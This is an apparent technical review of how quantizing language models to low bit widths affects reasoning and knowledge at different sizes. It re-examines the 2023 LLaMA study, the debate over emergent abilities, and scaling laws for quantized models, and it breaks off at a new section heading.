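# How low-bit language models change with size: when larger quantized models recover reasoning and when they do not

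## Quantization, model size and the tests that measure them

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers in fewer bits than the network used during training. In a large language model, most of those numbers are weights, which are learned values arranged in large matrices. The model multiplies them with its input to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Open models usually come with 16 bits per weight, in FP16 or BF16 format. Researchers call this unquantized version the full-precision model and measure the damage from quantization against it. An "8B" model has eight billion weights, and "size" or "scale" normally means this parameter count rather than gigabytes.

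Quantization saves memory. A model's weights take up parameter count × bits / 8 bytes, so a 7B model at 16 bits needs 7 × 16 / 8 = 14 GB, and a 65B model at 2 bits needs 65 × 2 / 8, or about 16 GB. A machine with room for a small model at full precision has almost enough room for one nine times larger, if the larger model can work with only four possible values per weight. Quantization also speeds up generation. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) points out that the processor reads all of the weights from memory for every token it generates, which limits its speed.

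Whether a larger model at lower precision is a better choice than a smaller one at higher precision depends on which abilities quantization damages and whether added size restores them. *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of Meta's LLaMA models, concluded that step-by-step reasoning gains more from added size than other abilities do, and that reasoning at 2 bits requires a large model.

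### From a weight to one of a few levels

A number with b bits can take 2^b values: 16 at 4 bits, 8 at 3 bits, 4 at 2 bits. The simplest quantizer finds the largest and smallest weight, spaces its levels evenly between them, and replaces every weight with the nearest level. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, write the distance between neighbouring levels as

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

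If a set of weights runs from −1 to 1, the step between levels at 4 bits is 2/15, or 0.133. The two levels closest to zero are −0.067 and 0.067, so a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.067. At 2 bits the step is 2/3 and the only levels are −1, −0.333, 0.333 and 1, so the same weight becomes 0.333, more than three times its true value. The error is at most half a step, which is 0.067 at 4 bits and 0.333 at 2 bits.

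Many practical quantizers shift the grid so that zero falls exactly on a level. *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), which describes Fujitsu's compression toolkit, gives the formula for this version. The computer stores the integer q = round(w / step) + z, clipped to the available range, and calculates with step × (q − z), where z is a whole-number offset. On this grid the weight of 0.10 becomes 0.133 at 4 bits. At 2 bits it becomes 0 and contributes nothing to the calculation.

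Most weights lie near the middle of the range, so the average error is smaller than the worst case. Sukthanker and Cameron calculated it for weights that follow a bell curve, with the best possible scale for each group. The mean squared error was about 4% of the weights' variance at 3 bits and 15% at 2 bits, so going from 3 bits to 2 adds far more error than removing any earlier bit.

A single extreme weight stretches the range and makes the grid coarser for all its neighbours. Quantizers limit this by giving each short run of weights, commonly 128 of them, its own step size, or scale. Smaller groups follow local variation more closely but need more scales, which take up space. One 16-bit scale per 128 weights adds 0.125 bits to each, so a "2-bit" weight takes up at least 2.125 bits.

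### Bits per parameter

The larger discrepancy between label and file size arises because publishers of quantized models usually keep the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output head (the matrix that turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token) and some sensitive layers at more than 2 bits. Sukthanker and Cameron divided file sizes by parameter counts for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The "2-bit" files released by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, averaged 2.82 to 3.62 bits per parameter for the 1.7B model and 2.42 to 3.12 for the 14B model. Two research methods that kept the head and embeddings at 16 bits averaged 4.65 bits per parameter on the 1.7B model.

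The embedding table makes up a larger share of a small model, so a small model's "2-bit" file tends to hold more bits per parameter than a large model's, which complicates comparisons across sizes. Memory use can also be well above the parameter count multiplied by the nominal bit width. In the 2023 LLaMA study, the 65B model used 22.9 GiB (nearly 25 GB) at 2 bits, though that figure may include working memory as well as weights.

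### Rounding a finished model, or training a rounded one

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it, using at most a small calibration set of sample text. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is the PTQ method that appears most often in studies of model size. It works through the model layer by layer, using the calibration text to find the inputs each layer receives, and rounds the layer's weights one column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error and keep the layer's output close to the original. GPTQ quantized a 175B model in about four hours on one GPU.

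Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the model's weights during training. Each training step computes with the rounded weights but applies the updates to a more precise copy. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can't use it to calculate updates. The usual fix is to calculate them as if the rounding had not happened. QAT can give excellent accuracy at very low bit widths, but Ichikawa and colleagues report that it can take hundreds of processor-hours, compared with minutes to hours for post-training quantization (PTQ).

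The accuracy of a 2-bit model can depend heavily on whether it was quantized after training or with quantization-aware training (QAT), so claims about 2-bit models are hard to interpret without knowing the method. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) averaged Qwen3-8B's scores on nine tests. The full-precision model scored 81.8%, a 2-bit version made with GPTQ, a post-training method, scored 2.9%, and one made with an earlier QAT method scored 60.4%.

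Programs can also quantize activations and the KV cache. Activations are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The KV cache stores some of these values for every earlier token so that the model does not have to recompute them at each step. Activations are harder to quantize than weights because they change with every input and often contain a few very large outliers. The cache grows in proportion to text length and can use as much memory as the weights. Most research on how model size affects quantization rounds only the weights and leaves both activations and the cache at 16 bits. Papers abbreviate this setting as W4A16 (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations) or W2A16 (2-bit weights, 16-bit activations).

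### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. These steps contribute a good deal to accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6B model on school arithmetic, and its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without them.

In the 2023 LLaMA experiments, worked examples in the prompt led the models to write a chain of thought. Reasoning models came later, and their developers train them to write a long chain, often thousands of tokens, before answering. The full chain for one problem is called a trace. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, call a trace closed when the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning. An unclosed trace usually means that the model was still reasoning when it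 hit the token limit, which recent studies commonly set at around 32,000 tokens. Some researchers, including Sukthanker and Cameron, accept a correct answer only if the trace is closed.

Intuitively, quantization should harm long reasoning more than single-letter answers. A reasoning model conditions each token on everything it has written so far, so a small error early in a trace can affect thousands of later tokens.

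### The tests and their chance levels

Chance level, the score expected from pure guessing, varies widely between tests. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, has about 1,000 test problems in school mathematics, each taking two to eight steps. The model must produce the number itself, so chance is about zero. MATH-500 is harder. *When2Think* (2026) describes it as 500 problems sampled from a larger collection that covers seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Its answers are also open, so chance is again about zero. AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year with whole-number answers from 000 to 999, so a guess succeeds about 0.1% of the time. With only 30 problems, one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points, so several research groups pool three or four years of problems.

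GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25% on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its compilers kept only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Zheng and colleagues group GPQA-Diamond under knowledge and science, while others treat it as a test of multi-step reasoning.

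The two main knowledge tests are MMLU and TriviaQA. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. MMLU does not measure knowledge alone, since some of its subjects are mathematics and its designers also wanted to test problem solving. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question–answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. It began as a reading test with supporting documents, but without them it tests recall. Its answers are open-ended, so random guessing scores about zero.

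The scoring method for a multiple-choice test matters as much as its content. The original MMLU procedure compares the probabilities a model gives the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, so even a badly damaged model should score near 25%. Zheng and colleagues instead let Qwen3 write out its reasoning on a cleaned-up version of MMLU. The 8B model, quantized to 2 bits with GPTQ, scored 6.4%, which is worse than guessing because a model can run out of tokens before it answers.

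### Retention

Because chance levels differ, raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much of a model's ability survives. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, subtract chance first:

retention = (quantized accuracy − chance) / (full-precision accuracy − chance)

The 2-bit Qwen3-8B that Sukthanker and Cameron trained scored 64.8% on MMLU, against 73.0% at full precision. Its retention is (64.8 − 25) / (73.0 − 25) = 39.8 / 48.0, or 83%. Dividing the two scores directly would give 89%, which overstates retention because guessing alone scores 25%. On MATH-500, the 2-bit model scored 92.2%, against 96.9% at full precision. Chance there is zero, so its retention is 95%.

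Retention can be negative. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond at full precision and 6.2% after GPTQ quantization to 2 bits, a retention of −54%. Presumably most of the 2-bit model's responses never reached an answer.

Turning the formula round shows why rising accuracy and rising retention are separate findings:

quantized accuracy = chance + retention × (full-precision accuracy − chance)

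A larger quantized model can score higher because it retains more of its full-precision accuracy or because its full-precision version was better to begin with. Suppose quantization always halves accuracy on some open-answer test. A small model then drops from 20% to 10% and a large one from 80% to 40%. The quantized score quadruples with size, although the larger model retains no more of its accuracy than the smaller one. LLaMA showed a similar pattern at 4 bits in the 2023 study. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 12.2% at 7B to 35.4% at 30B, while the 16-bit accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.7%. Retention was above 90% at both sizes, so almost all of the gain came from the better full-precision model. Someone choosing a model for a given amount of memory needs the quantized accuracy, but testing whether size reduces the share of accuracy lost to quantization requires the retention, which can't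 be calculated without a full-precision score at every size.

Retention can mislead at both ends of the accuracy scale. When accuracy is high, a small drop in retention can hide a large increase in errors. The 95% retention on MATH-500 corresponds to a rise in wrong answers from 3.1% to 7.8%, two and a half times as many. Retention is least reliable for small models on hard tests, because their scores are close to chance. Qwen3-1.7B at full precision scores only 38.7% on GPQA-Diamond, less than 14 points above guessing, so one question out of 198 changes its retention by almost 4 points, compared with 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B.

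How much accuracy a model keeps also depends on the rounding method. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B at 3 bits kept 38% of its above-chance accuracy with each weight rounded to the nearest level and 83% with GPTQ. This gap could easily hide the effect of parameter count, so a fair comparison across model sizes has to use the same method and bit width.

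## LLaMA at 7 to 65 billion parameters: the study behind the claim

In July 2023 Liu and colleagues tested whether quantization takes away the abilities that come with scale. They ran one quantization method at several bit widths on four sizes of LLaMA. A 65B LLaMA rounded to 2 bits still has 65 billion weights, but it wasn't obvious whether it would behave like a large model or a small one.

Researchers at the time called these abilities emergent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues had defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Liu and colleagues noted that there was no consensus on whether emergent abilities exist, but they kept the term and tested three such abilities.

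The first was in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from the prompt without further training. They measured it with MMLU and with BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of tasks that earlier language models had failed. They ran both tests "zero-shot", with no examples in the prompt, and "few-shot", with five examples for MMLU and three for BBH. For chain-of-thought reasoning they used GSM8K with worked examples. For instruction following they used a test they called AutoEval, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored each model's answers to 80 open-ended questions. They also measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of the next token, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 4, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

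Liu and colleagues quantized only the weights, using GPTQ-for-LLaMa, a public version of GPTQ. They didn't say how many weights shared each scale, which matters a good deal at 2 bits. The number was probably 128, because the sample commands on Ecosyste.ms' *GPTQ-for-LLaMa* page use that value and it fits the memory figures. At 2 bits, 65 billion weights take up 15.1 GiB. Embeddings and an output head at 16 bits add about 1 GiB, and one 16-bit scale per 128 weights adds 0.9 GiB. The total of about 17 GiB is close to the 17.8 GiB they reported for a loaded 2-bit 65B model, while groups of 32 would need about 20 GiB. The study's perplexity of 5.8 for 4-bit LLaMA-7B fits either group size, since a model card on Hugging Face lists 5.83 with groups of 128 and 5.77 with groups of 32.

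### Four bits: the gain from size was there before quantization

The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MMLU with five examples. The 65B model has no 16-bit or 8-bit scores because it didn't fit on the single GPU that Liu and colleagues used.

| Model | GSM8K, 16-bit | GSM8K, 8-bit | GSM8K, 4-bit | GSM8K, 2-bit | MMLU, 16-bit | MMLU, 8-bit | MMLU, 4-bit | MMLU, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
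| 7B | 13.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 3.8 |
| 13B | 16.4 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 14.8 |
| 30B | 34.7 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 0.2 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 26.1 |
| 65B | – | – | 48.5 | 0.8 | – | – | 63.0 | 22.6 |

(A later table in the same paper has slightly different "4-bit" scores for some of these models, such as 13.5% for the 7B on GSM8K. Those figures match the 8-bit results and look like a copying slip.)

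From the 4-bit scores, Liu and colleagues concluded that "increasing the model scale benefits the CoT [chain-of-thought] task the most". GSM8K accuracy did quadruple between 7B and 65B. But the 16-bit scores rose in almost the same way where they are available, so the gain came from better full-precision models, as the comparison of 7B and 30B showed. The 4-bit model was always within a point of the 16-bit model of the same size, and the sampling error on 1,319 test problems is also about a point, so there was almost no quantization loss for larger models to recover.

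It isn't clear that reasoning gained more than knowledge, either. Between 7B and 30B, 4-bit accuracy rose by 23.2 points on GSM8K and 23.1 on MMLU. The gains differed noticeably only from 30B to 65B, where GSM8K rose another 13.1 points and MMLU 5.7, and 65B is the one size without a full-precision score. As ratios, the gains from 7B to 65B are nearly equal. GSM8K accuracy rose by a factor of 4.0, and MMLU accuracy above its 25% chance level rose by a factor of 4.1, from 9.2 points to 38.0.

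Reasoning scores rose more with model size than scores on the other tests. At 4 bits, BBH with three examples rose only from 30.8% to 42.1%, and AutoEval was nearly flat, which led Liu and colleagues to suggest that a small model may be enough for following instructions. But AutoEval was a very forgiving test. GPT-3.5 gave the 2-bit 7B model 48% of the score it gave the comparison model, even though the 2-bit model's sample answer on working from home is a jumble of word fragments. In the version published in 2024, Liu and colleagues replaced AutoEval with a win rate against the 16-bit 7B model. The 4-bit 65B model won only 30% of these comparisons and the 4-bit 30B model won 53%, which is hard to believe because the 65B model did better on every other 4-bit test.

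Retention gives a slightly different picture. On five-shot MMLU the 4-bit models kept 90% of their above-chance accuracy at 7B, 95% at 13B and 97% at 30B. On GSM8K they kept 93%, 95% and 102%. Both series point towards larger models losing less, but the losses are too small and the tests too noisy to make much of it. Four bits was simply too mild a treatment to show whether size protects a model. (It was also the best use of a fixed amount of memory, a question that studies of scaling laws take up with many more models.)

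### Two bits: ten or eleven problems out of 1,319

Quantization to 2 bits greatly reduced performance. The 7B and 13B models scored 0.0% on GSM8K and the 30B model scored 0.2%, from which Liu and colleagues inferred that chain-of-thought reasoning at 2 bits needs a sufficiently large model.

These percentages represent very few problems, since each of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K is worth 0.076 percentage points. The paper elsewhere gives the 30B score to two decimals, as 0.15%, which is 2 problems. The 65B model's 0.8% is 10 or 11. If the three smaller models all had the same tiny chance of success, the 30B model would get both of two lucky answers one time in nine, so the contrast Liu and colleagues drew could easily be chance. Ten correct answers are too many to put down to chance, so the 65B model probably was a little better than the rest, though it still got more than 99% of the problems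 wrong. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, so a model that printed a plausible small number after broken reasoning would presumably be right now and then.

| 2-bit models | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, problems solved | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 or 11 |
| MMLU, no examples (%) | 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| MMLU, five examples (%) | 3.8 | 14.8 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| BBH, three examples (%) | 2.7 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
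| WikiText perplexity | 3937.9 | 142.6 | 25.1 | 77.8 |

Liu and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote. In one problem, a girl named Indras has 6 letters in her name, and her sister's name has 4 more letters than half of that. The sister's name therefore has 7 letters, and the two names have 13 in total. At 2 bits, the 7B model produced fragments of words and numbers. The 13B model wrote that the answer was 15 and repeated itself without any reasoning. The 30B model restated the problem correctly, then wrote that 6 − 4 = 4 and gave 4 as its answer. Liu and colleagues described this as a correct chain with inaccurate results, which seems generous, since the model chose the wrong operation and also got the subtraction wrong. The example is also a poor test of what quantization removed from the smaller models, because their 16-bit versions got the problem wrong too. The 7B model answered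 −4 and the 13B model answered 10.

The samples fail differently as the models get larger, going from gibberish to fluent text to something that resembles an attempt. The 2-bit models' perplexity also improved at first, falling from 3937.9 at 7B to 25.1 at 30B, though the 16-bit 30B model's was 4.1. But from 30B to 65B, perplexity rose to 77.8 and five-shot MMLU got worse, so larger 2-bit models weren't reliably less damaged over this range.

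Most of the MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. A 2-bit score of 2.3% is much worse than random, though Liu and colleagues called the 2-bit scores near-random. In their samples, the 2-bit 7B model answered a four-option question with "4 1 and, a", so the scoring evidently relied on the text the model wrote and counted a reply with no valid letter as wrong. With five examples in the prompt, the 30B model's score rose from 3.7% to 26.1%. Since that is only one point above guessing, it suggests that the examples taught the model to reply with a letter, but that the letter was hardly better than a random one. Liu and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that examples help low-bit models a great deal once they are large enough.

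The study's fine-tuning experiments also count against the idea that size was the obstacle. Before quantization, training the 7B model on problems with written-out reasoning raised its 16-bit GSM8K score from 13.1% to 38.0%. After rounding to 2 bits, it scored 2.6%, or 34 problems. That is very poor, but it is three times the score of the untuned 2-bit 65B model. The 13B model, trained the same way, scored 2.0% at 2 bits.

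In the study, GPTQ at 2 bits destroyed arithmetic reasoning in LLaMA at every size up to 65B. Since none of the 2-bit models could reason, the study doesn't show that 2-bit reasoning needs a large model. Later 2-bit models with far fewer weights do reason well after quantization-aware training.

### Why steady improvement can look like a threshold

Scores of 0.0, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.8 look like the foot of a curve that is about to take off, and it is tempting to read them as a threshold between 13B and 30B. Some simple arithmetic shows why that is risky. Suppose a problem takes five steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Then

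accuracy = p^5

The model solves 3% of problems at p = 0.5, 33% at 0.8, and 77% at 0.95. Each step becomes steadily more reliable, but someone who saw only the accuracy would say that the model could barely reason and then suddenly could.

The formula can also be used to estimate per-step success rates from scores. With five steps per problem, the 4-bit LLaMA scores on GSM8K correspond to rates of 0.66, 0.69, 0.81 and 0.87. The 2-bit 30B score corresponds to 0.27 and the 65B score to about 0.38. A model with a per-step rate of 0.25 would be expected to solve only about one problem in the whole test, so GSM8K can't distinguish a model that gets a quarter of its steps right from one that gets none right. These figures are rough because real problems vary in length, some steps are harder than others, and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

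Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this the basis of a general argument against emergence. They started from the observation that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, roughly as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which also changes smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and the errors are independent, then

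accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

For a long answer, this stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. A small test set makes the climb look sharper because it can't measure accuracies much below one divided by the number of questions.

They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with size on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed earlier reports of emergence on BIG-Bench, the larger collection from which BBH comes, and found that more than 92% of the cases involved one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or multiple-choice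 accuracy. They concluded that some reported abilities were artefacts of measurement and that others might be real.

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 doesn't help them. He also argued that a smooth measure would be important if it let researchers predict when accuracy will jump, but he had seen no good evidence that it did. He noted that some measures that give partial credit still jump. For example, the loss itself has a kink in transliteration into the phonetic alphabet.

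Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, objected to both the measure and the conclusion. If a model answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724, only one token needs changing, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also pointed out that the second set of graphs by Schaeffer and colleagues uses a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

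Other researchers looked for jumps in performance that remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU throughout training with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the right option. Performance still rose sharply only after the training loss fell below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. That is a good argument for differences between small and large models, but it doesn't apply to quantization, because rounding the weights doesn't remove any layers.

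Two studies in the survey by Berti and colleagues complicate both positions. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random starting point, and found that near the critical size the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a graph with only one model per size, as with LLaMA, could show a jump or not depending on luck. Sun and Wang compared 1,186 open models on six tests and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any of the tests, including GSM8K.

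*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) tracked how many of the internal features tied to particular capabilities remained prominent as models were pruned, meaning that a share of their weights was deleted. That number declined smoothly from the start, while the loss stayed flat until the number fell past a critical value, then rose sharply. The evidence covers only three models. If quantization works the same way, gradual damage to these features can lead to a sudden collapse in performance.

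The 2-bit LLaMA results fit Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fairly well. Perplexity, a continuous measure, improved enormously between 7B and 30B, while the number of GSM8K problems solved rose only from zero to two. Most of the gain from size therefore didn't show up on the reasoning test. Wei's point also holds, because a model with a perplexity of 25 is useless for arithmetic. But four model sizes with scores this close to zero are too little evidence to locate a threshold or show that one exists.

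### Repairing the 2-bit models

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the model caused the loss in accuracy. Each LLaMA layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They kept one part at 16 bits and rounded the other to 2. Keeping the feed-forward part at 16 bits raised five-shot MMLU accuracy from 3.8% to 22.5% for the 7B model and from 14.8% to 28.6% for the 13B model.

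Those are large gains, but the first still leaves the model below chance and the second leaves it less than four points above. They also take a lot of memory. The feed-forward part holds about two-thirds of LLaMA's weights, so a model with that part at 16 bits and the rest at 2 averages about 11 bits per weight. The ordinary 8-bit 7B model is smaller and scored 33.7%. The experiment is more useful for locating the damage than for fixing it. Liu and colleagues got better results with less memory by protecting only the final matrix of each feed-forward part and two of the attention matrices, chosen by how badly GPTQ had rounded them.

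The other repair was LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. Liu and colleagues applied it after quantization so the matrices could learn to compensate for the rounding. The table shows accuracy on MMLU with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | 2-bit memory (GiB) | 2-bit, before LoRA (%) | 2-bit, after LoRA (%) | 4-bit memory (GiB) | 4-bit, after LoRA (%) |
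|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 31.4 |
| 13B | 3.9 | 4.9 | 28.3 | 7.0 | 44.1 |
| 65B | 17.8 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 57.0 |

LoRA did nearly nothing for the 7B model but raised the 65B model's score by 33 points, which is the study's best evidence that size helps a model recover from quantization. The 65B model has no 16-bit score, but the untuned 4-bit version, at 57.1%, is a reasonable stand-in. Against that baseline, the 2-bit 65B model with LoRA kept 53% of the above-chance accuracy, while the 13B model kept 20% against its own 16-bit baseline. The 65B model had more trainable parameters than the 7B model (99.9 million against 20.0 million), but about half as many as a share of its weights. Part of the improvement must come from the model learning to reply with a valid letter, since the scores started so far below chance, but that can't explain a final score of 42.0%.

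Liu and colleagues emphasised that the repaired 2-bit 65B model beat the 16-bit 13B model, 42.0% to 41.4%, while using less memory. With five examples in the prompt, the 16-bit 13B model led, 47.0% to 44.4%. For anyone short of memory, the 4-bit 13B model is a better comparison. It scored 44.1% after LoRA and needed 7.0 GiB, well under half of what the 2-bit 65B model used.

The study reported these repairs only for MMLU, so we don't know whether LoRA after quantization would have restored any of the 65B model's arithmetic. Its only clear case of size aiding recovery at 2 bits therefore comes from a knowledge test, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning gains most from scale.

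### A wider test a year later

Li, Ning and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024), with 11 model families ranging from 125 million to 180 billion parameters. They tested four abilities: in-context learning, instruction following, multi-step reasoning and self-calibration (judging whether an answer is correct). For their basic runs they rounded the weights in groups, without the adjustments that GPTQ makes.

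With 4-bit weights, models with 13B or more parameters kept all four abilities within 2% of full precision. Smaller models needed 8 bits to keep multi-step reasoning and self-calibration within that margin. Li and colleagues warned that these recommendations might not transfer to other models or tasks. Their own dialogue test supports the warning, since LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA2-70B both lost more than 0.3 points on a ten-point scale at 4 bits.

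Model size mattered more at 3 bits than at 4. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a missing word from a long passage, plain rounding to 3 bits lowered LLaMA2-7B's score from 73.3% to 66.4% and LLaMA2-70B's from 79.0% to 76.5%. With AWQ, a more careful rounding method, the 7B model scored 69.6% and the 70B model 78.7%. The larger model started higher and lost less, a pattern the 4-bit LLaMA losses were too small to show. At 2 bits, the 7B model scored zero, while the 70B model scored 17.0% with plain rounding and zero with AWQ.

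Li and colleagues attribute the larger models' tolerance to their having fewer extreme weights. They measured this with kurtosis, which is higher when a distribution has more outliers. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, the kurtosis of the weights fell from 13.2 at 1.3B to 5.2 at 66B. But in LLaMA2 it was 4.93 at 7B and 4.83 at 70B, a difference too small to explain the LAMBADA results.

Li and colleagues found that the advantage reverses for activations. Larger models have more extreme activations and tolerate activation quantization less well than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when rounding the worst activation outliers to 8 bits hurt LLaMA-13B more than LLaMA-7B.

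Two of the models Li and colleagues tested help separate the effect of size from that of ability. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, performed about as well as LLaMA2-70B at 16 bits, but quantization hurt it about as much as it hurt 7B models. StableLM-3B matched the 16-bit performance of Falcon-40B in dialogue, but was about as sensitive to quantization as Falcon-7B. A small model that is unusually good for its size therefore doesn't seem to tolerate quantization as well as a large model does.

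Li and colleagues found mathematical reasoning to be one of the most fragile abilities, especially in small models, while common-sense reasoning held up about as well as in-context learning. In Google's Gemma models, however, in-context learning suffered more than mathematics. The ranking may partly reflect how they calculated it, because they divided each quantized score by the full-precision score without subtracting chance, which understates the loss on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU.

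They also sorted the 3-bit LLaMA2-70B's mistakes on math problems. About half were logic errors and about 20% were calculation errors, with the rest split between miscopied numbers and overlooked conditions. Even at 70B, then, 3-bit rounding mostly damaged the model's choice of what to do next. The 2-bit LLaMA-30B made the same kind of mistake when it subtracted 4 from the letters in Indras's name.

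## Scaling laws for quantized models: total bits and training data

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many models, that predicts performance from quantities such as parameter count and the amount of training text. Four LLaMA models are too few to distinguish a trend from chance, whereas scaling laws for quantized models are based on hundreds or thousands of measurements. The drawback is that the tests are ones that take little compute, mostly short questions or the loss on ordinary text. Some of these laws describe how best to use a fixed amount of memory, and others describe how much quantization degrades a given model.

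### Sixty billion weights at 4 bits or thirty billion at 8

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, asked which would be more accurate, a 60B model at 4 bits or a 30B model at 8 bits. Both have 240 billion bits of weights, or 30 GB, so the question is whether twice as many weights are worth more than twice the precision. Their unit of comparison was

total bits = parameter count × bits per parameter

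The bits per parameter include the scale that each block of weights shares.

The study included more than 35,000 experiments on five model families (OPT, Pythia/NeoX, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ), with 19 million to 176 billion parameters and 3 to 16 bits per weight. It rounded the weights without calibration text, a simpler procedure than GPTQ. Accuracy was the average score on four short tests, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, in Winogrande it picks the noun that a blank refers to, and in PIQA it picks the better of two ways to do an everyday task. The models saw no worked examples and wrote no chain of thought, so these results can't show how quantized models reason over many steps.

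For a given number of total bits, accuracy rose as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, then dropped at 3. Four bits was best at every size in every family except BLOOM-176B, where 3 bits was slightly but not significantly better. So a 60B model at 4 bits should be more accurate than a 30B model at 8 bits, which has the same total bits. The 2023 LLaMA study tested almost the same pair, and its 4-bit 65B model beat its 8-bit 30B model on both GSM8K and five-shot MMLU.

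When Dettmers and Zettlemoyer plotted accuracy against total bits, the curves for different precisions were almost parallel. One base curve plus a fixed offset for each precision fitted them well, while a power law in parameter count and precision fitted poorly. Where parallel curves are fairly straight, a small model loses about as many points of accuracy as a large one when precision drops from 16 bits to 4. This suggests that larger 4-bit models are better because larger models are generally better, not because quantization hurts them less. But average accuracy on four short tests is noisy (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer recommend perplexity instead), and the plot wouldn't show a loss that shrinks from two points to one.

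At 3 bits the curves were no longer parallel, and size didn't help. The largest OPT and Pythia models averaged about 35% across the four tests, where guessing would average about 31% (near zero on LAMBADA, 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the other two). GPT-2 and BLOOM stayed stable at 3 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer traced the collapse to outlier activations, which magnify rounding errors in the weights they are multiplied by. Keeping the 2% of weights that handle the worst outliers at 16 bits stabilised the 3-bit models, but 4-bit models were still more accurate for the same memory.

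The preference for 4 bits partly reflects the rounding methods of 2022. Shrinking the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 added 0.24 bits per weight and helped 4-bit models almost as much as a fifth bit. In a small comparison with blocks of 64, GPTQ at 2 bits reached a perplexity of 9.18, better than the 9.99 of the study's own method at 3 bits. Quantization-aware training lowers the optimal bit width further. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters at several bit widths. They found that 2-bit, 3-bit and ternary (three-level) weights performed about equally well at the same memory use, and generally better than 4-bit weights.

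### Parameters against training tokens

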